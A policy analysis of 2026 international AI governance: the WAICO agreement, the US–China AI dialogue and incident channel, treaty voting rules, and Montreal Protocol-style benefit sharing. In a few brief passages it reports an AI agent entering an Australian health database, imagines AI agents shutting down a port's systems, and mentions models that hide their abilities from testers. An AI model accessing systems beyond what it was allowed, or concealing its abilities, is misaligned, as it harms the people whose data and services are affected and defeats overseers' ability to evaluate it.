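How each state votes in future will be more informative than the totals. The December vote will add little information if every government repeats its position, since the same states sit in the committee and the full General Assembly. A similar draft from a sponsor that few governments distrust, such as Kenya or Brazil, would be a better test. If Germany and Japan supported it with the paragraphs on technology transfer and digital sovereignty intact, Russia's sponsorship would have been the main problem in November, whereas another no vote would mean they disagreed with the content. A draft that kept the content but was negotiated openly with all members from the start would help to test the procedural complaint.

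The test of the Panel is whether frontier companies and their governments give it unpublished information. Members could ask several laboratories for the results of the same safety tests and report how many answered. If most refused, the Panel would still be limited to reviewing published research, and states that wanted to know what a rival's laboratory was doing would need another body.

The Security Council could test its usefulness by voting on a draft resolution modelled on resolution 1540 and limited to AI assistance for biological weapons. All five permanent members have already renounced these weapons by treaty, and Amodei presented such a ban as something every country could support. If one of the five vetoed even that, there would be no reason to expect the Council to limit the training of frontier AI models.

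## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the US–China channel

Governments also made two agreements on AI outside the UN in 2026. In July, China and 28 other states signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is open to every state but does not include the United States. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold bilateral talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents.

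### From proposal to agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, no country formally announced it would join until the signing a year later, although Interfax reported that Russian President Vladimir Putin endorsed the idea in talks with Xi in February 2026. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), Chinese officials were still inviting all parties to take part in mid-June.

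Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November, the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Xinhua.

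The ministry calls every signatory a member, but most of them probably still have to ratify or formally accept the agreement. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the ministry said China was the first to do so. The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government accepted it later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China. It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. The Russian business site Klerk gives 26 November as the date for both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it, and may have confused the two.

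The best public list of members is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese policy on technical standards. Of the first 37 members, 16 are in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. It does not include India, although India belongs to BRICS, or any member of the European Union.

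SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half the world's population. The share is closer to 40 per cent, or roughly 3.3 billion of 8.2 billion people, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. Their share of AI computing power is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72 per cent and China about 10 per cent. That leaves 28 per cent for all countries outside the United States, and WAICO's members have far less than that.

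### What the agreement creates

WAICO's Council makes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. According to SESEC, the Council can admit observers, including states that have not joined, and set up working groups. It could therefore create a group on testing AI models without changing the agreement.

The organization's first priority is to help developing countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It is also meant to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work. Interfax reports that members also want to bring their technical standards closer together, make their systems compatible and encourage open-source development.

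WAICO describes itself as a supporter of the UN but is not part of the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said. His support makes it easier for hesitant governments to join but gives the UN no control over WAICO.

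Klerk reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, but the official announcements and press accounts leave out how the Council votes and who pays for the Secretariat. SESEC wrote after the signing that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. These details determine how much power China has. If each member had one vote and a majority decided, the other members could outvote China. If votes depended on contributions, China could have a veto, as it does at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has about 26 per cent of the votes and the most important decisions need 75 per cent.

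Safety is among WAICO's aims, but none of these accounts mentions a power to inspect a laboratory, limit a training run or demand a report after an accident. Its work on standards comes closest to a safety function. WAICO could, for example, run the cybersecurity tests for large models that China proposed in July, to let a ministry in Nairobi compare two models before buying one. Such tests would probably exclude military systems. Kazakhstan's notice on the draft agreement, as reported by the legal news site Zakon.kz, describes its purpose as developing common approaches to governance, standards and safety "exclusively" for civilian uses.

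### Is WAICO's position new?

The most detailed study of where WAICO fits came out a month before the signing. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared it with 14 other international instruments and institutions, including the EU's AI Act, the OECD's principles and the UN's two AI bodies. They scored each one on how widely it admits members, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to all, and on what it emphasises. For the second score they used this index:

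orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each principle gets 0, 0.5 or 1 point, depending on how strongly the founding text emphasises it. A text that fully emphasised only rights and safety would score −2, and one that fully emphasised all the other principles but neither of those would score +3.

| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth of membership |
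|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| African Union strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| OECD principles | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organization combined membership open to any state, no test of political values and an agenda that puts development first. Only China's own Initiative, which is a declaration, combined all three. They also find that none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies makes the gap between rich and poor countries its central concern, while six of the seven others do. That finding fits what African governments and the BRICS leaders have asked for.

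Guey and colleagues' chart makes the gap that WAICO fills look clearer than it is. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, also admits nearly every state, and its recommendation scores only half a point below China's Initiative. Scoring a single principle half a point higher would make the two equal. The index also has three terms on one side and two on the other, so a text that fully emphasised all five principles would score +1 and appear to favour sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues can correctly answer that UNESCO's text is built around human rights in a way that China's is not, but that argument comes from reading the texts, and the numbers add little to it.

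They acknowledge other limits. They scored WAICO from a proposal and most of the others from finished texts, and proposals tend to promise more. They also did not test whether other readers would give the same scores. Four of the five authors are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth is in Rio de Janeiro. Their locations don't make the scores wrong, and their data are public, but a second team outside the member states should repeat the scoring.

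WAICO's weakest score in the study is out of date. It received 1 on a scale of 0 to 5 for how much of its formal structure exists, which was the joint lowest. The signed agreement gives it a charter, a secretariat and a defined membership, so it should now score at least 3. The other two points are for voting rules and a budget.

### A home for excluded states or a tool of influence?

Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, set no political conditions for joining, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies founded in 2020. All three predictions have held up so far. Few countries besides Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both organizations.

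However, the predictions do not show what WAICO is for. Analysts cited by TNW see it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and asks whether WAICO's open structure will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards. The same members would be expected under both views, because the governments that other groups exclude also have the most to gain from a powerful sponsor.

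Good evidence supports the more sympathetic view. Developing countries have had little part in making the rules that now have influence, and WAICO gives them a permanent organization where they can agree on a common position. Guey and colleagues think this is its most likely role and call it "a caucus with an address". At the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global. This is a request to a supplier, but he could press it more effectively together with 37 other governments.

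The evidence of Chinese influence mostly concerns the organization's structure. China proposed the organization, hosts it, keeps the official record of who has joined and is by far its strongest AI developer. If WAICO matches buyers with suppliers, Chinese companies will probably make most of the sales. Other members also hope to gain sales. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said membership would help promote Russian products in foreign markets, Interfax reported.

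Both views may be right. Zambia's government can know that Chinese companies will benefit and still prefer WAICO to the alternatives, especially if no other group has offered it a vote. The arrangement would become harmful if members could no longer buy elsewhere, for instance because their hospitals' software worked only with Chinese models. That would also contradict China's demand that every country be free to choose its suppliers.

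### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The White House published its account of the September summit late on Friday the 25th. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments are to hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November. They will also have a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Treasury Secretary Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before.

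China described the agreement differently. In a statement the next day, it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, according to Reuters.

Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while most researchers use it for systems far beyond human ability. This difference could cause practical problems. If a Chinese company's AI agents shut down a port's computers, the incident would count under Trump's meaning but not under the researchers', because no system far beyond human ability exists. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

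Bessent gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying the governments expect to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also said they were setting up the direct channel, so it was apparently not yet working.

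The exchange on testing comes closer to managing frontier risk than any other part of the plan. If American testers found a reliable way to catch a model that hides its abilities, Chinese laboratories could use the method at once, and people everywhere would be safer. But testers who explain how they detect a dangerous ability may also reveal how to produce or conceal it. The two governments will probably find it easier to share methods than results.

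### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The understanding Bessent reported, that humans must always take part in military decisions, covers far more than what President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put the 2024 commitment in writing, but not the new understanding.

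Without a text, it is unclear what taking part means. An officer might study each target before approving a strike, or might switch on a system that then chooses targets all day. Missile defences sometimes have to fire within seconds, which leaves no time for an officer to study each target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Military planners from the two countries could write such scenarios together without revealing their weapons.

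Leaders of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC adopted the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (People's Daily, 2026) on 19 November. APEC includes the United States, China and Taiwan, the main maker of advanced AI chips. That would make it a useful place to discuss AI hardware, but its members act by consensus and make no binding commitments, so the text cannot limit anyone's AI development.

### Two states or many

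The two routes have nearly opposite strengths:

| | WAICO | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|
| States | 38 signatories | 2 |
| Share of world population | About 40 per cent | About 21 per cent |
| Share of AI computing power | Between 10 and 28 per cent | About 82 per cent |
| Form | Signed agreement | Each government's account of what they agreed |
| Planned work on danger | Standards and general cooperation | Incident warnings and exchanges on testing |

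Two governments can act quickly. In July 1963, after years of failed talks among larger groups, American, Soviet and British negotiators took eleven days in Moscow to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. More than a hundred countries later joined. But China denounced the treaty as a fraud to protect the monopoly of those who already had the bomb, and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. France also stayed out and continued testing there until 1974. Other states would be just as free to refuse an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing, and China would then be one of the powers accused of protecting a monopoly.

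Leaving out the rest of the world can also change what the two states agree to. In the earlier example with five states, when only two could build and each system added a 2 per cent chance of disaster, both developers gained while the other three lost. The two would agree to stop only if each system added a risk above 2.5 per cent, whereas all five deciding together would stop them above 1 per cent. If the risk is between 1 and 2.5 per cent, the two developers would agree to keep building even though this leaves the five states as a whole worse off.

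Wider participation would correct this only if the developers had to abide by the result. If the risk were again 2 per cent, and four states agreed not to build while a fifth stayed outside and built, the fifth would gain 6 and the others would lose 4 each. WAICO is in a similar situation on frontier AI, since the largest state outside it has the most computing power.

An incident channel requires less agreement than a limit, because both governments benefit from warnings even while they compete. It does little for other countries, however. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health database, a US warning to China would not have informed Australia. The channel also depends on what the two governments know. Under the White House accord, American companies report to their own boards, so the US government may not hear about an accident in time to warn anyone.

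The United States and China cannot count on each other to answer a call in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The same could happen after an AI incident that one side suspected was an attack.

China belongs to both arrangements and could connect them. It could share American warnings with WAICO's members, if the United States agreed, and raise their concerns in the bilateral talks. The United States could do the same for its allies. These exchanges wouldn't give the other countries an equal part in decisions, but those countries would at least hear about dangers that could reach them.

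### What would settle the question

WAICO's voting rules and accounts will show more about its purpose than its membership list will. Other members will have real control if they can adopt a decision that China opposes and if China pays for less than about a third of the budget. If China pays for nearly everything, the formal rules will matter less, because a Secretariat that depends on one government will avoid offending it. The nationality of the Secretariat's first head is weaker evidence, since host countries often get such posts.

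WAICO's dealings with suppliers would be a second test. Suppose Kenya asks WAICO for help finding a model for its clinics. If Brazilian, Indian or European developers can compete with Chinese ones on the same terms, and sometimes win, the matching service is useful to its members. If nearly all the contracts go to Chinese companies whatever the price, or if the technical standards fit only their products, SESEC's suspicion will look right. The strongest evidence would come from a dispute in which members asked a Chinese laboratory to explain a failure that had harmed them, and would depend on whether WAICO took up the request.

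Washington and Beijing could publish a shared definition of an incident to be reported through their channel, a deadline for reporting it, and the name of the office that responds. They could then run an unannounced drill in which one side reports an invented accident at night and they measure how long the other takes to respond. A real warning that embarrassed the government sending it would be much stronger evidence that the channel works than a successful drill. So would a decision to warn a third country that was in danger, because it would show that the channel doesn't serve only the two powers that built it.

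## Who would decide, and what would states get in return?

Neither WAICO nor the US–China channel has the power to stop a training run. Governments will give an international body that power only if they accept how it makes decisions, because other members may outvote them. Governments that give up the chance to build powerful AI will also want something in return.

### Five ways to decide

Deciding by consensus protects small states as fully as large ones, but it also lets one government hold up all the others. In 1996, for example, India blocked a nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus.

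Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, and it passed by 158 to 3. The treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states have to ratify it and India is one of them. A majority can adopt a text over a state's objection but can't make that state carry it out. Large states also have a reason to distrust equal votes, since the 129 least populous UN members make up two-thirds of the General Assembly but have only about 8 per cent of the world's people.

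The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives more votes to members that commit more money. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes and China about 6 per cent. The most important decisions need 85 per cent, so the United States can block them alone. In 2010 members agreed to give emerging economies a larger share, but the change took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power, the United States would have 72 per cent of them by Epoch AI's estimate, enough to pass any decision alone even under a two-thirds rule.

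The IAEA reserves seats on its board for technical leaders without giving them extra votes. The outgoing board chooses the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, along with the leading state in any region that has none of the ten. The full membership elects another 22, which brings the board to 35. In June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3 to find Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Russia and China voted against the finding but could not block it. However, the board could only refer the matter to the Security Council, where both states have a veto.

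The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer requires a double majority to tighten the limits on a chemical. At first, two-thirds of the parties could do so if they accounted for at least half of all consumption, which favoured the richest users. The parties dropped the consumption condition in London in 1990. Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), the text they agreed there, requires the two-thirds to include a majority of the developing countries that get special treatment and a majority of the other parties. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, without a new ratification. In practice the parties have relied on consensus, but each group knows that the other cannot overrule it.

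### The same vote under each rule

The vote of 79 to 57 on Russia's draft in November 2026 shows how much depends on the rule:

| Rule | Working example | Result of 79 to 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Conference on Disarmament | Fails, since one objection is enough |
| One state, one vote | UN General Assembly | Passes by simple majority (58 per cent), but fails at two-thirds, which needs 91 of the 136 votes |
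| Weighted votes | IMF | Depends on the weight of the 57 |
| Reserved seats | IAEA board | Depends on who has a seat |
| Double majority | Montreal Protocol | Depends on which group the 57 belong to, and fails anyway if two-thirds must also agree |

The draft would probably have failed under the IMF's voting weights. The United States, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia voted no and together have about 30 per cent of the IMF's votes. China, India, Russia, Brazil and Mexico voted yes and together have about 15 per cent. Weights based on population would favour the yes side, because China and India alone have more than a third of the world's people.

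A board can reverse the whole committee's result even though each board member has one vote. Suppose opponents of a proposal hold eight of ten reserved seats, and the other 25 members split 15 to 10 in favour, roughly as the whole committee did. The proposal then fails by 18 votes to 17.

Under the double majority, suppose 46 of the 136 voting states are richer and 90 are poorer. If the 57 opponents are 42 richer states and 15 poorer ones, the proposal fails because the richer group rejects it by 42 to 4. If the opponents are 20 richer states and 37 poorer ones, it passes because both groups approve it, by 26 to 20 and 53 to 37. The November vote looked more like the first case, since most of the prominent opponents were rich.

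### What each side could accept

In its texts, China asks for decisions by consensus, which would give it a veto. It would refuse a system that weighted votes by computing power, which would leave it with about 10 per cent of the total. A double majority, which requires majorities among both developed and developing countries, might suit China if it counted as a developing country, as it does under the Montreal Protocol. It would still have only one vote among more than a hundred in that group.

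BRICS leaders also want consensus. Most African governments would gain more from equal votes, because Africa has 54 votes at the UN. A double majority would give developing countries less power than equal votes would, since together they could block a rule but not impose one on richer states. Middle powers with technical strengths, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, would benefit from reserved seats.

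The United States government rejects any international authority over its laboratories. If a later administration changed that policy, it would probably ask for consensus or for voting weights like the IMF's, since either would let it block decisions. Advocates of common limits need a voting rule under which no single state can block decisions. MIRI's model treaty would not provide this at first, because its council would have only two members and either could block a decision.

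Consensus is therefore the rule that the largest number of governments might accept now, and the one least able to restrain any of them. But the United States and China have both belonged for decades to an ozone treaty whose other members can tighten its limits even if they object. They accepted this for chemicals that industry could replace, and any party can leave on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years. AI matters far more to both countries, so the precedent shows only that neither government objects to binding majority votes in principle.

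An AI treaty could use different rules for different decisions. States could write the treaty by consensus and lower its ceiling each year by double majority. The inspectors' order to stop a run could take effect at once unless a board voted to overturn it. Before the Appellate Body lost its judges, WTO members settled disputes in a similar way, adopting each ruling unless every member objected, including the winner. If the country with 20,000 chips received a stop order on the 100th day, its allies would need a majority on the board to overturn it, and a single ally could not block the order.

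The double majority should probably divide states into two groups by computing power rather than wealth. One group could contain the states whose chips can reach the ceiling within 100 days, and the other could contain all other states. China would then be in the same group as the United States and its allies, who might outnumber it, so Beijing would ask for a higher threshold in that group. A threshold high enough to protect China would amount to a veto for both China and the United States.

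### How the Montreal Protocol paid for participation

The Montreal Protocol bound rich and poor states to the same goal of ending the use of chemicals such as CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It offered developing countries extra time and money to comply, and restricted trade with countries that did not join.

A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year could delay each reduction by ten years, provided it did not go above that level in the meantime. This limit was generous for a large country. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have used about 340,000 tonnes a year, roughly a third of world consumption in 1986. Rich countries therefore had a strong interest in helping China move away from the chemicals early.

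In London the parties agreed to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra cost of refitting a refrigerator factory to use another gas. Richer parties contribute according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget. Seven developing and seven other countries sit on the committee that spends the money. Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI* sets the same double majority for the committee's decisions, so they need support from both donors and recipients.

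The London text also tied developing countries' duties to the money and technology they received. A developing country that could not comply because either had not arrived could notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties then had to consider its case at their next meeting, and until then nobody could start proceedings against it. Few treaties give poorer states such a direct remedy when richer ones break their promises.

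The trade rules put pressure on countries outside the treaty. Parties had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They could exempt a non-member they found to be fully complying with the limits, so a country could keep its trade without joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had created the fund.

The Multilateral Fund's budgets were modest. It lists $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and mostly between $450 million and $575 million for each later three-year period. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants, 10,584 projects and 144 countries assisted. At $30,000 each, $4.5 billion would buy 150,000 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power in May 2026.

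The world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The original measures may also avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, IISD reports, because many of the chemicals trap heat. The fund was only partly responsible for these results, since chemical companies had substitutes to sell and made money from the change.

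Even the best-known fund of this kind depends on what its donors feel able to pay every three years. They have become less generous since the parties extended the treaty in 2016 to HFCs, coolants that warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* set a record budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, but only about $526 million of it was new contributions. For 2027 to 2029, the treaty's expert panel estimated a need of between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, allAfrica later reported. Only $360 million of that is new, nearly a third less than in the previous period.

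The trade rule would suit AI better than the ten-year delay. Under it, a supplier would have to sell chips to any state that kept to the ceiling and let inspectors confirm it. China cannot gain access this way under American export controls, because they apply to it as a country under an arms embargo, however safely its laboratories operate.

Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to detect than producing banned gases, because scientists can measure those gases in the air and a secret training run leaves no comparable trace. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one CFC were rising when they should have been falling. Most of the increase came from eastern China, where the authorities then closed down illegal producers.

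### A promise without agreed terms

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the detailed terms of its central exchange for later. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating companies would make a fifth of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the World Health Organization (WHO) in a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. An annex was supposed to set out each side's duties in detail.

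Developing countries want laboratories and companies that use shared pathogen material to sign enforceable contracts. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the pathogen sequences. No one can require users to share the vaccines they make from these sequences without knowing who the users are.

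*WHO* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes the September round as calm but without consensus. Delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part. After another round in November, governments said they would finish the annex for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Countries cannot sign or ratify the main agreement until the annex is ready.

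Developing countries have reason to insist on contracts. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples after learning that a foreign company had used one of its strains to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Four years later, WHO members agreed on a scheme in which manufacturers sign contracts to supply part of their production in a pandemic. The scheme covers only influenza, but it shows that companies will accept binding terms when they need the samples.

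AI negotiators could easily repeat the mistake of 2025. A government that stops its national laboratory gives up that work immediately, while the promised access to foreign models may come years later. It could restart the laboratory if the promise failed, but by then its researchers might have left and its chips would be out of date. The Montreal Protocol avoided much of this problem by settling the fund before the limits applied to most developing countries.

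### What is on offer in AI

Current offers differ in who pays, whether the giver can withdraw them and whether they spread the abilities that a common limit is meant to contain:

| Offer | Who pays | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it spread dangerous abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN capacity fund | Voluntary donors | Yes, by not renewing its gift | Little, if it pays for small clusters and training |
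| Access to a model over the internet | The supplier, the user or a fund | Yes, within hours | Some, since users can misuse it or train on its outputs |
| Rented computing power | The same | Yes, quickly | Depends on the amount and on who checks its use |
| Open-weight release | The developer | No, but it can stop publishing new models | Yes, permanently, if the model has them |
| China's training places | China | Future places only | Little |

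An advisory body appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the UN fund, and in February 2026 he gave it a target of $3 billion. At the October price of $2.74 an hour, renting 1,000 H100s for a year costs about $24 million. The whole fund could therefore give 100 countries a cluster of that size for 15 months, which would be enough to adapt models to local languages and run them in public services. Each cluster alone would be far too small to reach 10²⁶ operations in that time, but all 100 together could do it in about a month, so the fund would have to prevent anyone from combining them.

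The fund's main weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. A government that stopped training AI models in return for rented chips could lose those chips after an election in a donor country. Contributions under the Montreal Protocol follow an agreed scale, though even those have fallen.

Access to models or computing power in return for safeguards is the offer closest to the nuclear bargain. MIRI's treaty includes a version of it, and so do other plans that would reserve chips for members. Providing access spreads danger less than handing over the model itself, because the supplier can refuse harmful requests. But the supplier can also cut everybody off, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

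The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan suggests a partial solution. Since 2019 it has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill a large power reactor once. A country that accepts inspections can buy from this stock if its normal supply fails for political reasons. Donors paid about $150 million to set it up. States could likewise keep an encrypted copy of an agreed AI model in a neutral data centre, and the treaty body could run it for any member whose supplier had cut it off. Unlike the uranium, the copy would need replacing every few months, and it would be an obvious target for thieves. If an American company supplied the model, the US government would also have to promise not to block the updates with an export order.

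Open-weight release gives recipients the most independence. Chen Jiachang, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told a UN meeting in May 2026 that an open-source community built by Chinese industry had 170,000 models and served 20 million developers, Global Times reported. Those totals don't measure how capable the models are. A clinic that relies on one of these models cannot count on getting the next version, because the company that makes it may sell that version instead.

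Anyone can remove a published model's safeguards, so publication is the wrong way to share a model that gives real help with biological weapons. It may be the best way to share less dangerous models. A treaty could require leading companies to publish each older model once inspectors had found it safe enough. Poorer states would get models that nobody could switch off, and the companies would lose little because they would have better ones to sell. However, if a safety test missed a dangerous ability, the model could not be recalled.

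China's training offer is the easiest to accept. In July 2026, China promised 5,000 specialised places for developing countries, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. That is about 35 places for each of the 144 countries that the ozone fund has assisted. China also leads a Group of Friends at the UN, an informal circle of governments that discuss how to build AI skills. By May it had held four open meetings and three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives, according to Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*. Trained officials would keep their skills even if China ended the programme, and better-informed negotiators would help poorer states in any talks. But a few dozen trained people are small compensation for giving up a national frontier laboratory, though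 China doesn't present the places as compensation or ask states to accept any limit in return.

### Equal participation with unequal duties

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, the November 2025 study that Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led for the World Internet Conference, is an attempt to reconcile the two sides of the dispute. It calls for all countries to be able to develop and use AI equally and to take part in setting the agenda, negotiating rules and writing standards. Each country's duties would depend on its level of development, technical capacity and ability to govern AI. The leading developers would have to assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and those affected by the models would have a right to supervise them.

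The study gives good reasons for broader participation. Only seven of the UN's 193 members had joined all seven of the main recent AI governance initiatives, and 118 had joined none. Relative to average incomes, African countries pay 10 to 30 times as much as developed countries for AI chips.

It also goes further than China's official texts in responding to danger. In an emergency, states would act together to suspend hazardous research, restrict money and technology, or halt a deployment. A new UN platform, with a mandate from the General Assembly, would coordinate this work, and international conventions could gradually give the platform power over its members.

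But the study proposes no voting rule for using that power. It asks for fair, transparent procedures, hearings on major decisions and consensus-building. Hearings could be useful to a state like Australia, which could have used one to question OpenAI and the US government in public after an OpenAI agent got into its health database. But hearings would not settle who can stop a training run when the state concerned objects. That state could block the order if the platform needed consensus, and if a General Assembly majority were enough, the United States and probably China would stay out.

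The precedents in the study do not fill this gap. For emergency action, the study cites the committee that WHO convenes during outbreaks, but that committee advises the director-general, whose recommendations do not bind governments. The study also suggests tying a country's international reputation to its compliance record. This might influence a small state that needs investors, but the United States has already been willing to stand almost alone in several UN votes on AI.

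Each country's duties would depend on whether level of development or technical capacity comes first. China could ask for lighter duties because of its level of development, but it would have some of the heaviest if capacity came first. The study's sentence about leading developers suggests that capacity does. It counts in the study's favour that this sentence would cover Alibaba and Tencent, whose employees contributed to the study. The proposal would be stronger with a numerical threshold, like the ozone treaty's 0.3 kilograms, that decided each country's category without an argument over what to call it.

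The study suggests financing AI development through bonds, special AI funds at the World Bank and regional development banks, and partnerships with private companies to build computing centres. It also suggests reducing some countries' debts if they meet development targets. It gives no sums and does not say who would bear the losses. A government that borrowed to buy chips might still be repaying the loan after the chips became obsolete. The United States would have a large influence over World Bank money because it is the bank's biggest shareholder. Since the debt relief would reward development and not safety, a country could receive it while ignoring a common limit.

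The study also calls for "controllable and secure" sharing of algorithms, data and computing power. It accepts that some transfers are dangerous but does not specify who would decide which ones. China's demand that others stop obstructing its access to chips raises the same difficulty.

### What would settle the question

States could use a low-stakes decision to test whether the United States and China would accept being outvoted on AI. They could create a register of AI incidents and let a double majority decide what members must report. If either country refused, neither would accept majority votes on its laboratories, and advocates of common limits would have to build on what the two could agree between themselves. If both accepted, the parties could try the same rule on standards for testing models before applying it to a ceiling.

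A supplier could offer one country a binding contract for access to AI in return for limits on its own development. An American company might guarantee Kenya's health ministry ten years of access to a model of a stated quality, with a copy in a neutral data centre and compensation for any interruption. Kenya would agree to keep its training runs below a ceiling and admit inspectors. The US government would have to promise, by law or treaty, not to override the contract except for a narrow list of reasons, subject to outside review. Whether it agreed would be better evidence of the value of American access than another declaration on sharing benefits. The same offer from a Chinese company would test Beijing's promises in the same way.

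Governments could also publish their terms. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, for example, could say how much computing power, money and guaranteed access they would want in return for accepting a ceiling, and the United States, China and Europe could say what they would offer. If the figures were close, negotiators could settle the difference. If the poorer states wanted the ability to train frontier models themselves, a $3 billion fund would not be enough, and paying more would spread the danger that the ceiling was supposed to contain.
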